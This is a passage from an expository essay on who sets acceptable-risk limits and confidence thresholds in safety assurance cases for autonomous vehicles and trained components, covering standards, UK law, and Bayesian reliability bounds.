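ALARP can permit too much risk when technology is poor, and a fixed limit gives no reason to improve a system that already meets it. Kläs and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the assurance case for a learned component should argue separately that its risk is within a fixed limit and that it is as low as reasonably practicable. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficulty with AMLAS to which they were also responding. AMLAS divides a claim of sufficient safety into claims that the data are sufficient and that the model is sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how good the model turns out to be, and vice versa, so a reviewer cannot judge either claim on its own.

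The 2021 proposal uses the example of a robot that carries goods around a factory where people also work. A forklift driver can tell when a pedestrian has seen the truck and is waving it through. To work as flexibly, the robot needs a trained model that recognises this gesture, and the dangerous error is detecting permission when nobody has given it.

The first claim is that the model makes this error in at most one in N cases. The developers derive N from a criterion with a fixed limit, such as a positive risk balance or MEM, and support the claim with tests on data not used to build the model. The claim also needs a stated confidence level, chosen separately from N.

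The second claim is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The evidence for it comes mostly from building and analysing the model. Nobody knows, for instance, how many training settings a team should try, so the proposal has the team track what each kind of effort achieves and stop when further effort brings little improvement. Specification and operation contribute to both claims, since the team must define the task well and later notice if the factory changes or the model meets situations where its output is uncertain.

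Suppose forklift drivers misread the gesture once in 2,000 cases and the developers accept that as their limit. If the model errs once in 5,000 cases, the first claim holds. But if another month of data collection would halve the errors at modest cost, the second claim fails until the team has done it. If the best practicable model errs once in 500 cases, the second claim holds but the first fails, and the robot should not use the gesture. If an argument mixed the two criteria, readers could be impressed by the team's efforts and overlook the missed limit.

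The structure shows a reviewer where value judgments are needed but leaves them open. Kläs and colleagues deliberately did not discuss how to derive N, because it depends on the function and its use. What ratio of cost to benefit is reasonable is also left open, and they say it varies with the product's business case. They accepted that critics could attack both claims, because engineers know little about which safety measures work best for trained models and have little operating experience to support a numerical target. To address this, they proposed collecting data during use and strengthening the argument over time.

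### What the standards and the law leave open

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, explicitly excludes N or anything like it. The scope statement in UL (2023) excludes legal and policy issues, including what level of product risk is "actually acceptable to society", and ethical issues, including how to resolve questions of acceptable risk and compare the severity of different losses. UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable risk levels.

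A developer needs a level of acceptable risk in mind to use UL 4600, because the standard requires an argument that the risk is acceptable. One of its examples is a vehicle that is not designed to drive in snow. If snow falls that was not forecast, the vehicle stops in its lane, which is itself dangerous. The developer argues that this will happen rarely enough for the extra risk to be acceptable, and the developer also decides what counts as rare enough.

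ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies rather than broken parts. For example, a camera system may work as built but be unable to recognise a pedestrian in glare. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), the standard defines an acceptance criterion as a criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. A validation target is a value developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. The standard also refers to performance targets for parts of the system but does not define them.

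The SOTIF standard defines a chain of values but supplies none of them. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) found that the standard permits both qualitative and quantitative criteria, and that it lists GAMAB, positive risk balance, ALARP and MEM as valid rationales for quantitative ones. The developer chooses a rationale and then looks for a benchmark. *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022) observes that developers rely heavily on average rates of deaths or crashes per mile or hour, and then work out how many miles or hours of testing they need.

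The choice of average can affect safety more than anything the engineers do afterwards. Suppose all drivers together cause 10 injuries per 10 million kilometres, while sober, attentive drivers cause 6 over the same distance. A developer could follow the standard using either figure, but the first would allow two-thirds more injuries.

Some methods try to make the derivation more systematic. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* describes one that counts violations of a vehicle's safety goals and permits less strict numbers for less critical goals. This is sensible, since phantom braking on an empty road matters less than failing to brake for a child. But the weights given to different violations play the same role as w in the screening example, so they need the same kind of justification.

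ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. According to Wolny and colleagues, it treats the safety case as the key deliverable and describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 has the same goal. The related standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts. This definition relies on society's judgement but does not identify anyone who can report that judgement. Wolny and colleagues add that the ISO/PAS 8800 argument can become part of a larger safety case for assessment under UL 4600, which leaves acceptable risk out of scope. A manufacturer that follows all of these standards therefore still has to set the acceptable level of risk.

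The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in law. It requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, and Wolny and colleagues summarise the final test in that process as a judgement that the overall residual risk is acceptable. The test sets no numerical threshold. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the developer, so the provider has to make this judgement first.

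European product law leaves details, including threshold values, to technical standards. Manufacturers need not follow these harmonised standards, but authorities presume that those who do meet the corresponding legal requirements. This leaves the committees that write the standards to decide what risk is acceptable, though they may not do so. Wolny and colleagues found that the Commission's requests to the standards bodies did not specify how much detail the standards needed, and that neither the AI Act nor the EU's Machinery Regulation explains why meeting its requirements is enough for safety.

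Under this arrangement, a model's legal treatment may depend on how far a standards committee has got with its work. Wolny and colleagues consider a trained model that detects people near a machine and does not keep learning in use. Without a harmonised standard for such products, the manufacturer may need an outside body to assess it, and the AI Act then treats it as high-risk. With such a standard, the same model could fall into a category with lighter duties.

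### The case for letting developers choose

One good reason for leaving numbers out of these documents is that risk depends on context. The shuttle poses a different risk on an empty service road than outside a school. In medicine, Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among Covid patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which change with demand and capacity. A single detection rate for every road, or a single error rate for every hospital, would be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

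This is a sound argument against a universal performance threshold. It is a weaker argument for letting each developer choose its own threshold, because a regulator could instead set a limit on harm and require developers to work out what performance that limit demands in each setting. Without a common limit, outsiders struggle to compare assurance cases. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an opinion paper by an assurance consultant, gives the example of California, where developers of self-driving cars report how often a human had to take over. Some firms boast of thousands of miles between interventions. But the figure depends on how demanding the test routes were, what the company counted as a safety-critical handover and what risks it was willing to take, so a cautious company can look worse than a reckless one.

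Developers also define the operating domain. NCC Group warns that they may choose conditions that are profitable or technically easy, play down the limits when selling the product, and then stress those limits after an accident. A developer that cannot meet its target in rain can meet it by excluding rain from the domain. This may be the safest choice if the vehicle really does stay off wet roads, but the target then covers fewer conditions than the same target set by a developer that includes rain. NCC Group would give regulators a say in the domain, for instance by requiring every system to cope with the vulnerable road users common in its domain.

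Another reason to leave thresholds open is that technology changes faster than standards. When UL 4600 appeared, the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL therefore let developers choose how to achieve safety but fixed how they must describe it. A required detection rate for one type of camera could have become obsolete within a few years or discouraged companies from using something better.

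Only some numbers become outdated as technology changes. A detection rate is specific to a particular design. A limit on how many pedestrians a fleet may injure per million miles applies whether the cars use cameras or radar, and better technology makes it easier to meet. The pace of change is a reason to leave numbers like detection rates to engineers and to review those like injury limits from time to time.

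If the threshold is left open, a team can also choose it after seeing the test results. Suppose a team tests its detector, finds that it misses 4% of signs and then writes a requirement of no more than 5%. The finished case will contain a requirement and a test that meets it, and a reviewer who sees only that document cannot tell which came first. This can happen without dishonesty, because the team may have had no firm idea of what was achievable until it saw the results, and 5% may have seemed reasonable afterwards. The team could guard against this with little effort by making a dated record of the threshold and its derivation before the final tests. If it later has a good reason to change the value, it can record that too.

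The most persuasive argument for letting developers decide is that they know their system best. They know which sensors fail in low sun, how the model behaves when it is unsure and what another safeguard would cost. A regulator that set a detection rate without this knowledge could easily choose the wrong one. NCC Group reports a significant shortage of cyber security skills in Britain's certification agencies, and warns that agencies without this expertise may be unable to enforce even well-written principles.

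Even a developer that knows how often its system will fail has no special expertise in deciding how much failure other people should accept, and it has money at stake. A looser threshold brings an earlier launch and lower costs, while most of the additional harm falls on others. NCC Group fears that financial interests could distort the definition of "safe enough" to suit the business model. Lawsuits and lost reputation discourage loose thresholds, but they come after the harm, and they have the most effect where victims can show what went wrong.

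The people who would bear the harm also have little say. A pedestrian at a crossing, for example, is not a customer and cannot protect himself by refusing to buy an unsafe product. Burr and Leslie consider the participation of those affected necessary for an assurance case to have moral legitimacy and "social license". They also see it as a guard against "ethics washing", in which a company uses the language of ethics for show.

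Together, these arguments support having someone other than the developers set the limit on harm. The developers should then turn that limit into requirements for a detector, because that step needs detailed knowledge of the system.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to set a limit on acceptable risk by law. The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles to guide decisions on whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

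It took years to choose which driver automated vehicles should be measured against. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation document on the principles, reports that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland put forward three options for how safe a vehicle should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions recommended that the minister choose. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

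The present government published draft principles on 17 June 2026, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). According to Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, the wider rules were still under discussion in late November. MPs had recently debated automated vehicle safety, and the Institute of the Motor Industry was calling for compulsory competence standards for technicians.

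The Act would allow a stricter standard than the careful and competent driver, but the draft requires only that vehicles be "equivalent" to that driver. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that extra demands could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also wants to match a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same benchmark and requires a structured safety case. In June the government expected that regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

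Most of the draft's ten principles describe how vehicles should behave, such as obeying traffic law, staying under control, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and being predictable. One principle addresses the problem of the city with more injured pedestrians. It requires vehicles to improve safety for all and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, but the draft does not specify how much.

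The government considered and rejected a numerical standard, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results. If, for example, careful drivers seriously injured someone once in 5 million miles, an equally safe fleet of 100 vehicles, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would be expected to cause 0.6 such injuries a year. A fleet twice as dangerous would be expected to cause 1.2, so one injury in the first year would be unsurprising either way. The government also pointed out that safety varies between types of road, that collision records from some police forces have been unreliable, and that collision figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

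These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the test for authorisation. But the government may still need a number, because the Act also requires it to monitor every year whether the two outcomes have come about. Larger fleets elsewhere have already produced figures. The consultation document cites research by Waymo, an American self-driving taxi operator, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. The government cautions that other companies, or later fleets in Britain, may have different results. If it published a limit for the annual review, companies would at least know in advance what result would count as failure.

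The government considers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers. In an assurance case, this step from behaviour to safety would be a sideclaim that needs evidence. A car could signal, give way and keep its distance perfectly during an assessment and still have a rare fault that no examiner saw. NCC Group objected to the human benchmark partly because machines can fail in ways that no competent human would. It argued that developers should instead design vehicles to avoid unsafe states and to fail predictably.

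The benchmark is still loosely defined. *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the government's press release, describes it as higher than the average driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is developing an assessment for automated lane keeping, more exactly defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) recommends criteria that set the benchmark at the level of only the very best drivers. A vehicle that drives slightly better than the average driver would meet the press release's benchmark but not the other two.

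Under the draft, any human-driver data that developers use should come from comparable places and circumstances, and from British drivers who obey the rules and are neither impaired nor distracted. This would usefully stop a developer from using the more lenient of the two averages in the earlier example. The draft still leaves the minister to decide, for each vehicle, how closely it must match those drivers.

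### Independent assessors and the people exposed

An independent assessor could instead make that decision, or at least advise on it, depending on what the assessor has to check. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but allows it to be someone inside the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The assessor reports how far the case conforms to the standard, and the company does not have to show the case itself to anyone outside.

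Such an audit can catch a missing hazard or a claim with no evidence, but it cannot establish that the developer chose an acceptable level of risk, because the standard doesn't specify one. In Europe, an outside organisation called a notified body assesses some machinery, but Wolny and colleagues warn that following the available guidance on safety cases can hardly guarantee that such a body will accept the argument. An assessor without a criterion must either accept the developer's or apply its own. In the second case, someone with less to gain from a launch sets the threshold, but the public has no more say in it, and two assessors may reach different answers.

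The public seems to want independent checks. The study for the Department for Transport included six workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and a rural part of Norfolk. Participants thought government should set the safety benchmark, and they were wary of letting developers set their own standards or assess their own performance. They placed most trust in independent certification and data on real-world outcomes, and openly distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

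The workshops also show how hard it is to derive a threshold from a consultation. Participants described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and most knew little about actual collision rates. Many drivers thought most people already drove carefully and competently, but many non-drivers felt unsafe on the roads and disagreed. When the researchers presented scenarios with accidents, participants often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided the accident, a much stricter standard than the law intends.

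People can still help choose a number, even though few would have a view on the right false positive rate for a screening tool. A health service could explain what a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy involve, then ask people eligible for screening whether they would accept 116 more false alarms to find one more cancer. Their answers would vary, and someone would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement. The developers could then set the cut-off using a value of w based on the answers of people who would be affected by both kinds of error.

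## How much confidence a decision needs

Nobody can directly observe whether a system meets a limit on harm, so people can only become more or less sure that it does. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that works correctly on 4,602 test demands in a row, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. If every probability of failure per demand seemed equally plausible before the tests, there is now a 99% chance that the true probability is below 1 in 1,000, about a 90% chance that it is below 1 in 2,000, and only a 37% chance that it is below 1 in 10,000.

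Suppose the limit is 1 in 2,000. Given the same test results, a regulator who requires 80% confidence should accept this system, and one who requires 99% should reject it. A limit on risk is therefore not enough to decide whether to accept a system. Someone must also set a confidence threshold, which is the minimum confidence in the claim that a given stakeholder should require before accepting the system. Without a threshold, a developer can choose between making a strong claim with little confidence and a weaker claim with more.

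### Confidence in a test and belief in an argument

In classical statistics, the 99% in the first example means that if the system failed once in 1,000 demands, only about 1 in 100 test runs of this length would finish without a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews the Bayesian approach, in which assessors start from a prior, which is what they believed before the tests, and update it with the results. Their 99% is how strongly they believe that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The two figures are almost equal here because the prior treated all failure probabilities as equally likely. An assessor who knew that the supplier's last five systems had each failed about once in 500 demands should be less than 99% confident after the same tests.

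Like the 93% for the shuttle's detector, both figures depend on the assumption that the tests represent real use. Bishop and colleagues also list the assumption that the check on the results catches every failure. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that both assumptions hold, and gives the claim no credit if either is false. Their confidence is then 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. Ten times as many tests would bring the statistical confidence very close to 100%, but the assessor's confidence would only rise to 90%.

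Belief in the whole argument covers even more, such as whether the developers found all the hazards. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats this belief as a subjective judgement, preferably reached by consensus among assessors, rather than a measured frequency. A regulator who asks for 99% confidence has to specify which kind, because test results can give 99% confidence while belief in the whole argument is far lower.

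Some engineers distrust numbers for such judgements because the numbers look more precise than they are, a danger Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can mislead too, as when officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

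### Probably level 2, on average level 1

Many engineering standards sort systems into levels according to how rarely they must fail. IEC 61508, a general standard for computer-based safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, level 1 covers average failure probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each higher level lowers that range by a factor of ten.

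Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked in *Confidence* what an assessor should expect from a system that is probably in level 2. They represented the assessor's belief as a curve over possible failure probabilities that peaks at 0.003, well inside level 2. The curve is lopsided because the true value cannot be below zero but could be ten or a hundred times higher than 0.003.

They used a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithm of the failure probability follows the familiar bell shape. If μ is the centre of that bell and σ its spread, then

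peak = exp(μ − σ²)

average = exp(μ + σ²/2)

so the average is exp(1.5σ²) times the peak. An assessor who becomes less sure has a larger σ, and the average moves up even if the most likely value stays where it was.

The average failure rate matters because it is the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 demands and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10. The probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 92, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility.

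With the peak fixed at 0.003, the log-normal formulas give these averages:

| Confidence that the system is in level 2 or better | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 0.009 |
| 67% | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.018 |

At about 67% confidence, the average reaches 0.01, the boundary with level 1. Below 67% confidence, the most likely value may still be in level 2, but the assessor should expect the system to fail at a level 1 rate. The crossing point depends on the peak, and is about 63% for a peak of 0.005 and 73% for a peak of 0.001. Bloomfield and colleagues repeated some of the analysis with a different lopsided curve, and the results changed little.

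The edition of IEC 61508 that they examined did not specify how much confidence each level requires. Its part on software did not mention confidence, while its part on hardware specified 70% confidence for some failure data. At 70% confidence, this system would be only just inside level 2, as the table shows.

To find out whether real beliefs are lopsided, they ran an experiment with 12 experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-rated systems. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety function, based on a published nuclear case study, and judged its probability of failure. They judged it three more times, first after individually asking for more information, then after everyone had seen all the answers, and finally after discussing it together.

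Three experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was in level 2 or better, yet their average failure rate was 0.01, on the boundary of that level. In the log-normal model, 90% confidence corresponded to an average of 0.005. If the experts' most likely value was similar to the model's, their remaining 10% doubt must have included much higher failure rates than the model allows. The experiment was small and recorded the experts' beliefs without checking whether they were right. Bloomfield and colleagues used it mainly to argue that a lopsided curve is plausible.

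As a rule of thumb, safety assessors treat a system as level 1 if the evidence points to level 2 but they have doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dropping at least two levels when the argument depends mainly on the developer having followed a prescribed process.

Something similar happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its emergency shutdown software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system also provided protection. The regulators accepted the less strict requirement, and later testing gave high confidence that the software met it.

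But nobody had settled how confident the regulators needed to be in either figure. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as certain.

### What a margin of ten can guarantee

Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when that reasoning is sound. Suppose an expert is prepared to state only one belief: with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure on demand is below y. Many curves fit that statement. The most pessimistic one places each part of the belief as high as the statement allows. The share 1 − x sits at y itself, and the remaining x sits at 1, where the system fails every time. The chance that the next demand ends in failure is therefore at most

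(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

To guarantee 1 in 1,000 from a claim of 1 in 10,000, an expert with doubt x in the claim needs x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x to be no more than 0.001. So x can be at most about 0.0009, which means the expert must be at least 99.91% confident in the claim. An expert who is 99% confident can guarantee only about 1 in 100.

A stronger claim barely reduces the confidence needed, because the doubt x cannot exceed the target. Even an expert who claims that the system is perfect needs 99.9% confidence to guarantee a target of 1 in 1,000. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the required confidence is above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that real experts were unlikely to express such confidence, and that others would not believe them if they did.

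The bound can be criticized for assuming certain failure whenever the claim is false. A claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is false even if the true figure is 1 in 9,000, and the first day of testing would probably expose a system that fails every time. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but consider it harder to defend. Under that assumption, the worst possible failure probability would be 0.01 instead of 1, and the required confidence would fall from 99.91% to about 91%.

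Bishop and colleagues agreed that the bound was too conservative to be useful on its own, and used test results to relax it. A single success rules out a system that always fails. After n successes, the most pessimistic curve still has two points, but the upper one moves from 1 to a lower value, which depends on n. Their figures for an expert who starts with a claim of 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005, include these:

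| Demands without failure | Guaranteed limit if the expert was 90% confident | Guaranteed limit if the expert was 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

An expert who was 99% confident beforehand can guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 after ten successful tests. So few tests are enough mainly because of that prior confidence, which has to come from other evidence, such as analysis of the design. The tests must also be representative, and the check on their results must be perfect.

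No matter how long testing continues, the guaranteed limit never falls below the original 0.0005. The expert can lower it by assigning, before testing, some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50% and the overall confidence is still 99%, 100 successes lower the limit to 0.00028. Assigning such a probability could be reasonable for a short program with a formal proof of correctness, but it doesn't help with a trained detector, because its developers expect it to make errors.

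Those errors will usually show up in testing, so a method for learned components must handle observed failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the approach to include such failures and found that a single stated belief is then not enough. A pessimist can assign all the favourable belief to a perfect system, which the first failure rules out, and the rest to systems that are almost certain to fail. After that failure, the worst-case chance of future success is zero, no matter how many successes follow.

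To avoid this, assessors must also justify a belief that the failure probability lies in a middle range, small but above zero. That belief is plausible for a learned component, but they need evidence for it. In Salako and Muhammad's examples, conservative assessors also needed roughly ten times as many test demands as assessors who began by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely.

The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim. A prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction for the next demand may not do so for the next 1,000 demands, so assessors cannot choose one "cautious" prior and reuse it throughout a case.

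### How much of the risk comes from doubt

The worst-case bound is one version of a more general calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula, which they take from a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, for including the possibility that the assurance argument is wrong:

R = P × R(ok) + (1 − P) × R(not ok)

P is the confidence that the argument is correct. R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if nobody can rely on it. They give no worked numbers, but suppose that an argument puts the chance of failure at 0.0001 per demand, that assessors are 95% confident in it, and that the chance would otherwise be 0.01. Then

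R = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0006

The total is six times the figure in the argument, and 84% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Making the system ten times safer in the case where the argument is right would reduce the total only to 0.0005, while raising confidence in the argument to 99% instead would reduce it to 0.0002.

The same formula gives the confidence that a risk limit demands. With a limit T between the two risks, setting R equal to T and solving for P gives

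P = (R(not ok) − T) / (R(not ok) − R(ok))

For a limit of 0.001, the required confidence in this example is about 91%. If R(not ok) is 1, the required confidence rises to 99.91%, which matches the worst-case result.

R(not ok) therefore deserves the most scrutiny. It is also the hardest number to estimate, because it is the risk when the developers have misunderstood something about their system. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the total risk in the example would rise to about 0.005. A wrong argument can still have a true conclusion, so R(not ok) may be lower than the risk when the claim is false. Past experience with systems that lacked a sound argument would help with the estimate, but little exists for a new technology.

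Engineers can sometimes reduce R(not ok) without knowing what the mistake is. A campus shuttle that runs at walking pace will do limited harm even if everything its developers believe about the detector is wrong. If R(not ok) is already below the limit, the decision requires no confidence in the main argument, but it does require confidence that the speed limiter works.

### Why a developer and a resident can disagree

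Nešić et al. (2021) explain that in many methods, assessors calculate their belief in a claim and treat the claim as true once that belief passes a predefined threshold. They can use the formula above to derive the threshold from a risk limit, but people who gain and lose different amounts from a system may want different thresholds.

Suppose a stakeholder gains a benefit B from accepting a system if the claim is true and suffers a loss L if it is false. Rejecting it changes nothing. If P is the stakeholder's confidence in the claim, the average gain from accepting is

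P × B − (1 − P) × L

This is positive when P is greater than L/(L + B). The shuttle's developer might gain 1 unit if the claim is true and lose 9 if it is false, through recalls and lost contracts. Its threshold is 9/10, or 90%. A resident on the route might gain 1 unit from a more convenient bus and lose 999 if the claim is false, because of the chance of serious injury. The resident's threshold is 999/1,000, or 99.9%.

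An assurance case that justifies 95% confidence should satisfy the developer but not the resident, even if they agree completely about the evidence. The confidence each of them needs depends only on the ratio of the loss L to the benefit B, so each can measure gains and losses on their own scale.

The derivation makes many simplifications, and some of them change the answer. For example, it treats all false claims alike, but a claim can be false by a small margin. Suppose that in nine out of ten cases where the claim is false, the shuttle is only slightly worse than promised and the resident still gains 1 unit. In the tenth, the resident loses 999. The average loss when the claim is false is then 99 units, and the resident's threshold falls to 99%.

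Rejecting the system may also do harm. If the present bus is dangerous enough that keeping it is worth −99 units to the resident, then accepting a safe shuttle is worth 100 units more than rejecting it, and accepting an unsafe one is worth 900 less. The threshold falls to 90%, the same as the developer's. A resident who would otherwise walk along a quiet path has no such reason to accept less confidence.

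There are usually options besides acceptance and rejection. The university could run the shuttle for a month with a safety driver, which would reduce L and provide more evidence. The two people may also have different values of P. A resident who cannot see a confidential assurance case has good reason to be less than 95% confident, and so may reject the shuttle even with a threshold of 95%.

The formula also assumes that people accept any gamble whose average outcome is positive. Someone who gives large losses more weight than the average does will want a higher threshold, and someone who will not accept any risk of injury in exchange for convenience will reject any threshold below 100%. The calculation also leaves out whether the resident consents.

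Liability can bring the thresholds closer together. If the developer had to bear the resident's loss as well as its own, and both were measured in money, its L would rise from 9 to 1,008 and its threshold to 99.9%. Without such an arrangement, the outcome depends on who decides. Some industries have standards for how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found no such standard for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and noted that this left developers to decide how much was enough. They also argue that required confidence should rise with the harm a system could do. A developer that counted only its own losses could accept much less confidence than that principle would require.

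Salako and Muhammad also treat the decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting. Their cautious assessor accepts only if the worst-case probability of future success is above a minimum. They take that minimum as given, so someone still has to weigh the gains and losses to set it.

### As confident as reasonably practicable

After Sizewell B, a British study group on computers in nuclear safety discussed a companion to the ALARP rule for reducing risk, under which developers should also be as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP) that they have achieved the level of risk they claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say the group recommended this, while Bishop and colleagues say it was suggested during the group's discussions. In its 1998 report, the group asked for the importance of confidence to be recognised in official guidance. By 2011, nobody had adopted ACARP as a formal requirement.

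ACARP applies ALARP's weighing of cost against benefit to work such as testing and independent analysis, which may not change the system itself.

Such work can reduce risk because it may lead the developer to withdraw a system whose argument is wrong. In the earlier example, confidence in the argument is 95%, and the risk per demand is 0.0001 if the argument is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Suppose a test campaign would expose four out of five systems whose argument is wrong and would raise no false alarms. There is a 4% chance that it will expose this system and the developer will withdraw it. If the campaign finds nothing, confidence rises to about 99%. Over 1,000 demands, the expected number of failures falls from about 0.6 to 0.2. If each failure does £1 million of harm, the campaign prevents £400,000 of harm on average. It would clearly be worthwhile if it cost £50,000, but hard to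 justify if it cost £20 million.

The saving depends on the developer's willingness to act on a bad result. If it would release the system anyway, the campaign prevents nothing.

ACARP also shares ALARP's main weakness, because it sets no minimum level of confidence. If the best practicable evidence for a trained detector supports only 70% confidence, the developer has satisfied ACARP, but neither the developer nor the resident in the example should accept the system. The problem is extreme in aviation, where Bishop and colleagues cite a required failure probability of one in a billion per hour for some flight-critical electronics and doubt that anyone could ever convincingly claim high confidence in such figures. ACARP therefore needs a minimum confidence threshold, just as ALARP needs an upper limit on risk.

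Someone also has to judge which further checks are practicable, and the developer pays for them. Britain's nuclear safety principles, reissued in 2006, partly address this by requiring independent "confidence-building". A team independent of the suppliers must check the finished software and how it was produced, and the whole test programme must be independently assessed. The principles do not specify how much confidence these checks must provide.

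## Judging confidence across a whole argument

Independent checks can raise confidence in an argument, but someone still has to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. This is difficult because real cases are large. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports that six published cases averaged 370 nodes, including 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence. Assessors can search such a case for mistakes. They can also give each part a confidence score and use those scores to calculate one for the top claim.

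### Searching for defeaters

The search for defeaters often begins with a vague suspicion. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, a reviewer who distrusts part of an argument attaches a node to that part of the diagram, even if the node only records that something seems wrong. Someone then investigates and either dismisses the suspicion or turns it into a defeater specific enough to check. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three ways to deal with a defeater.

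The campus shuttle's detector missed 5 of 1,000 stop signs in photographs from June. A reviewer might raise the defeater that it will miss more signs in winter. If the team tests the detector on 1,000 photographs from December and it misses 40, the result sustains the defeater, and the team has to change the argument, the detector or the months in which the shuttle runs. If the detector misses only 6, the result refutes the defeater, though the team may keep a record of it because later reviewers are likely to have the same worry. Snow might still begin to fall while the shuttle is out. The team could decide that this is too rare and too brief to matter, and accept it as a residual doubt.

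Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Even a sustained defeater does not usually show that the claim is false. Photographs from June are poor evidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 signs all year, but the claim may still be true.

To accept a residual doubt, the team must show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst harm that could follow, is below some threshold. Small doubts can add up. Automatic code checkers often leave questions that a person has to settle by reading the code, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such doubts might be acceptable but 100 might not. Their method does not set the threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

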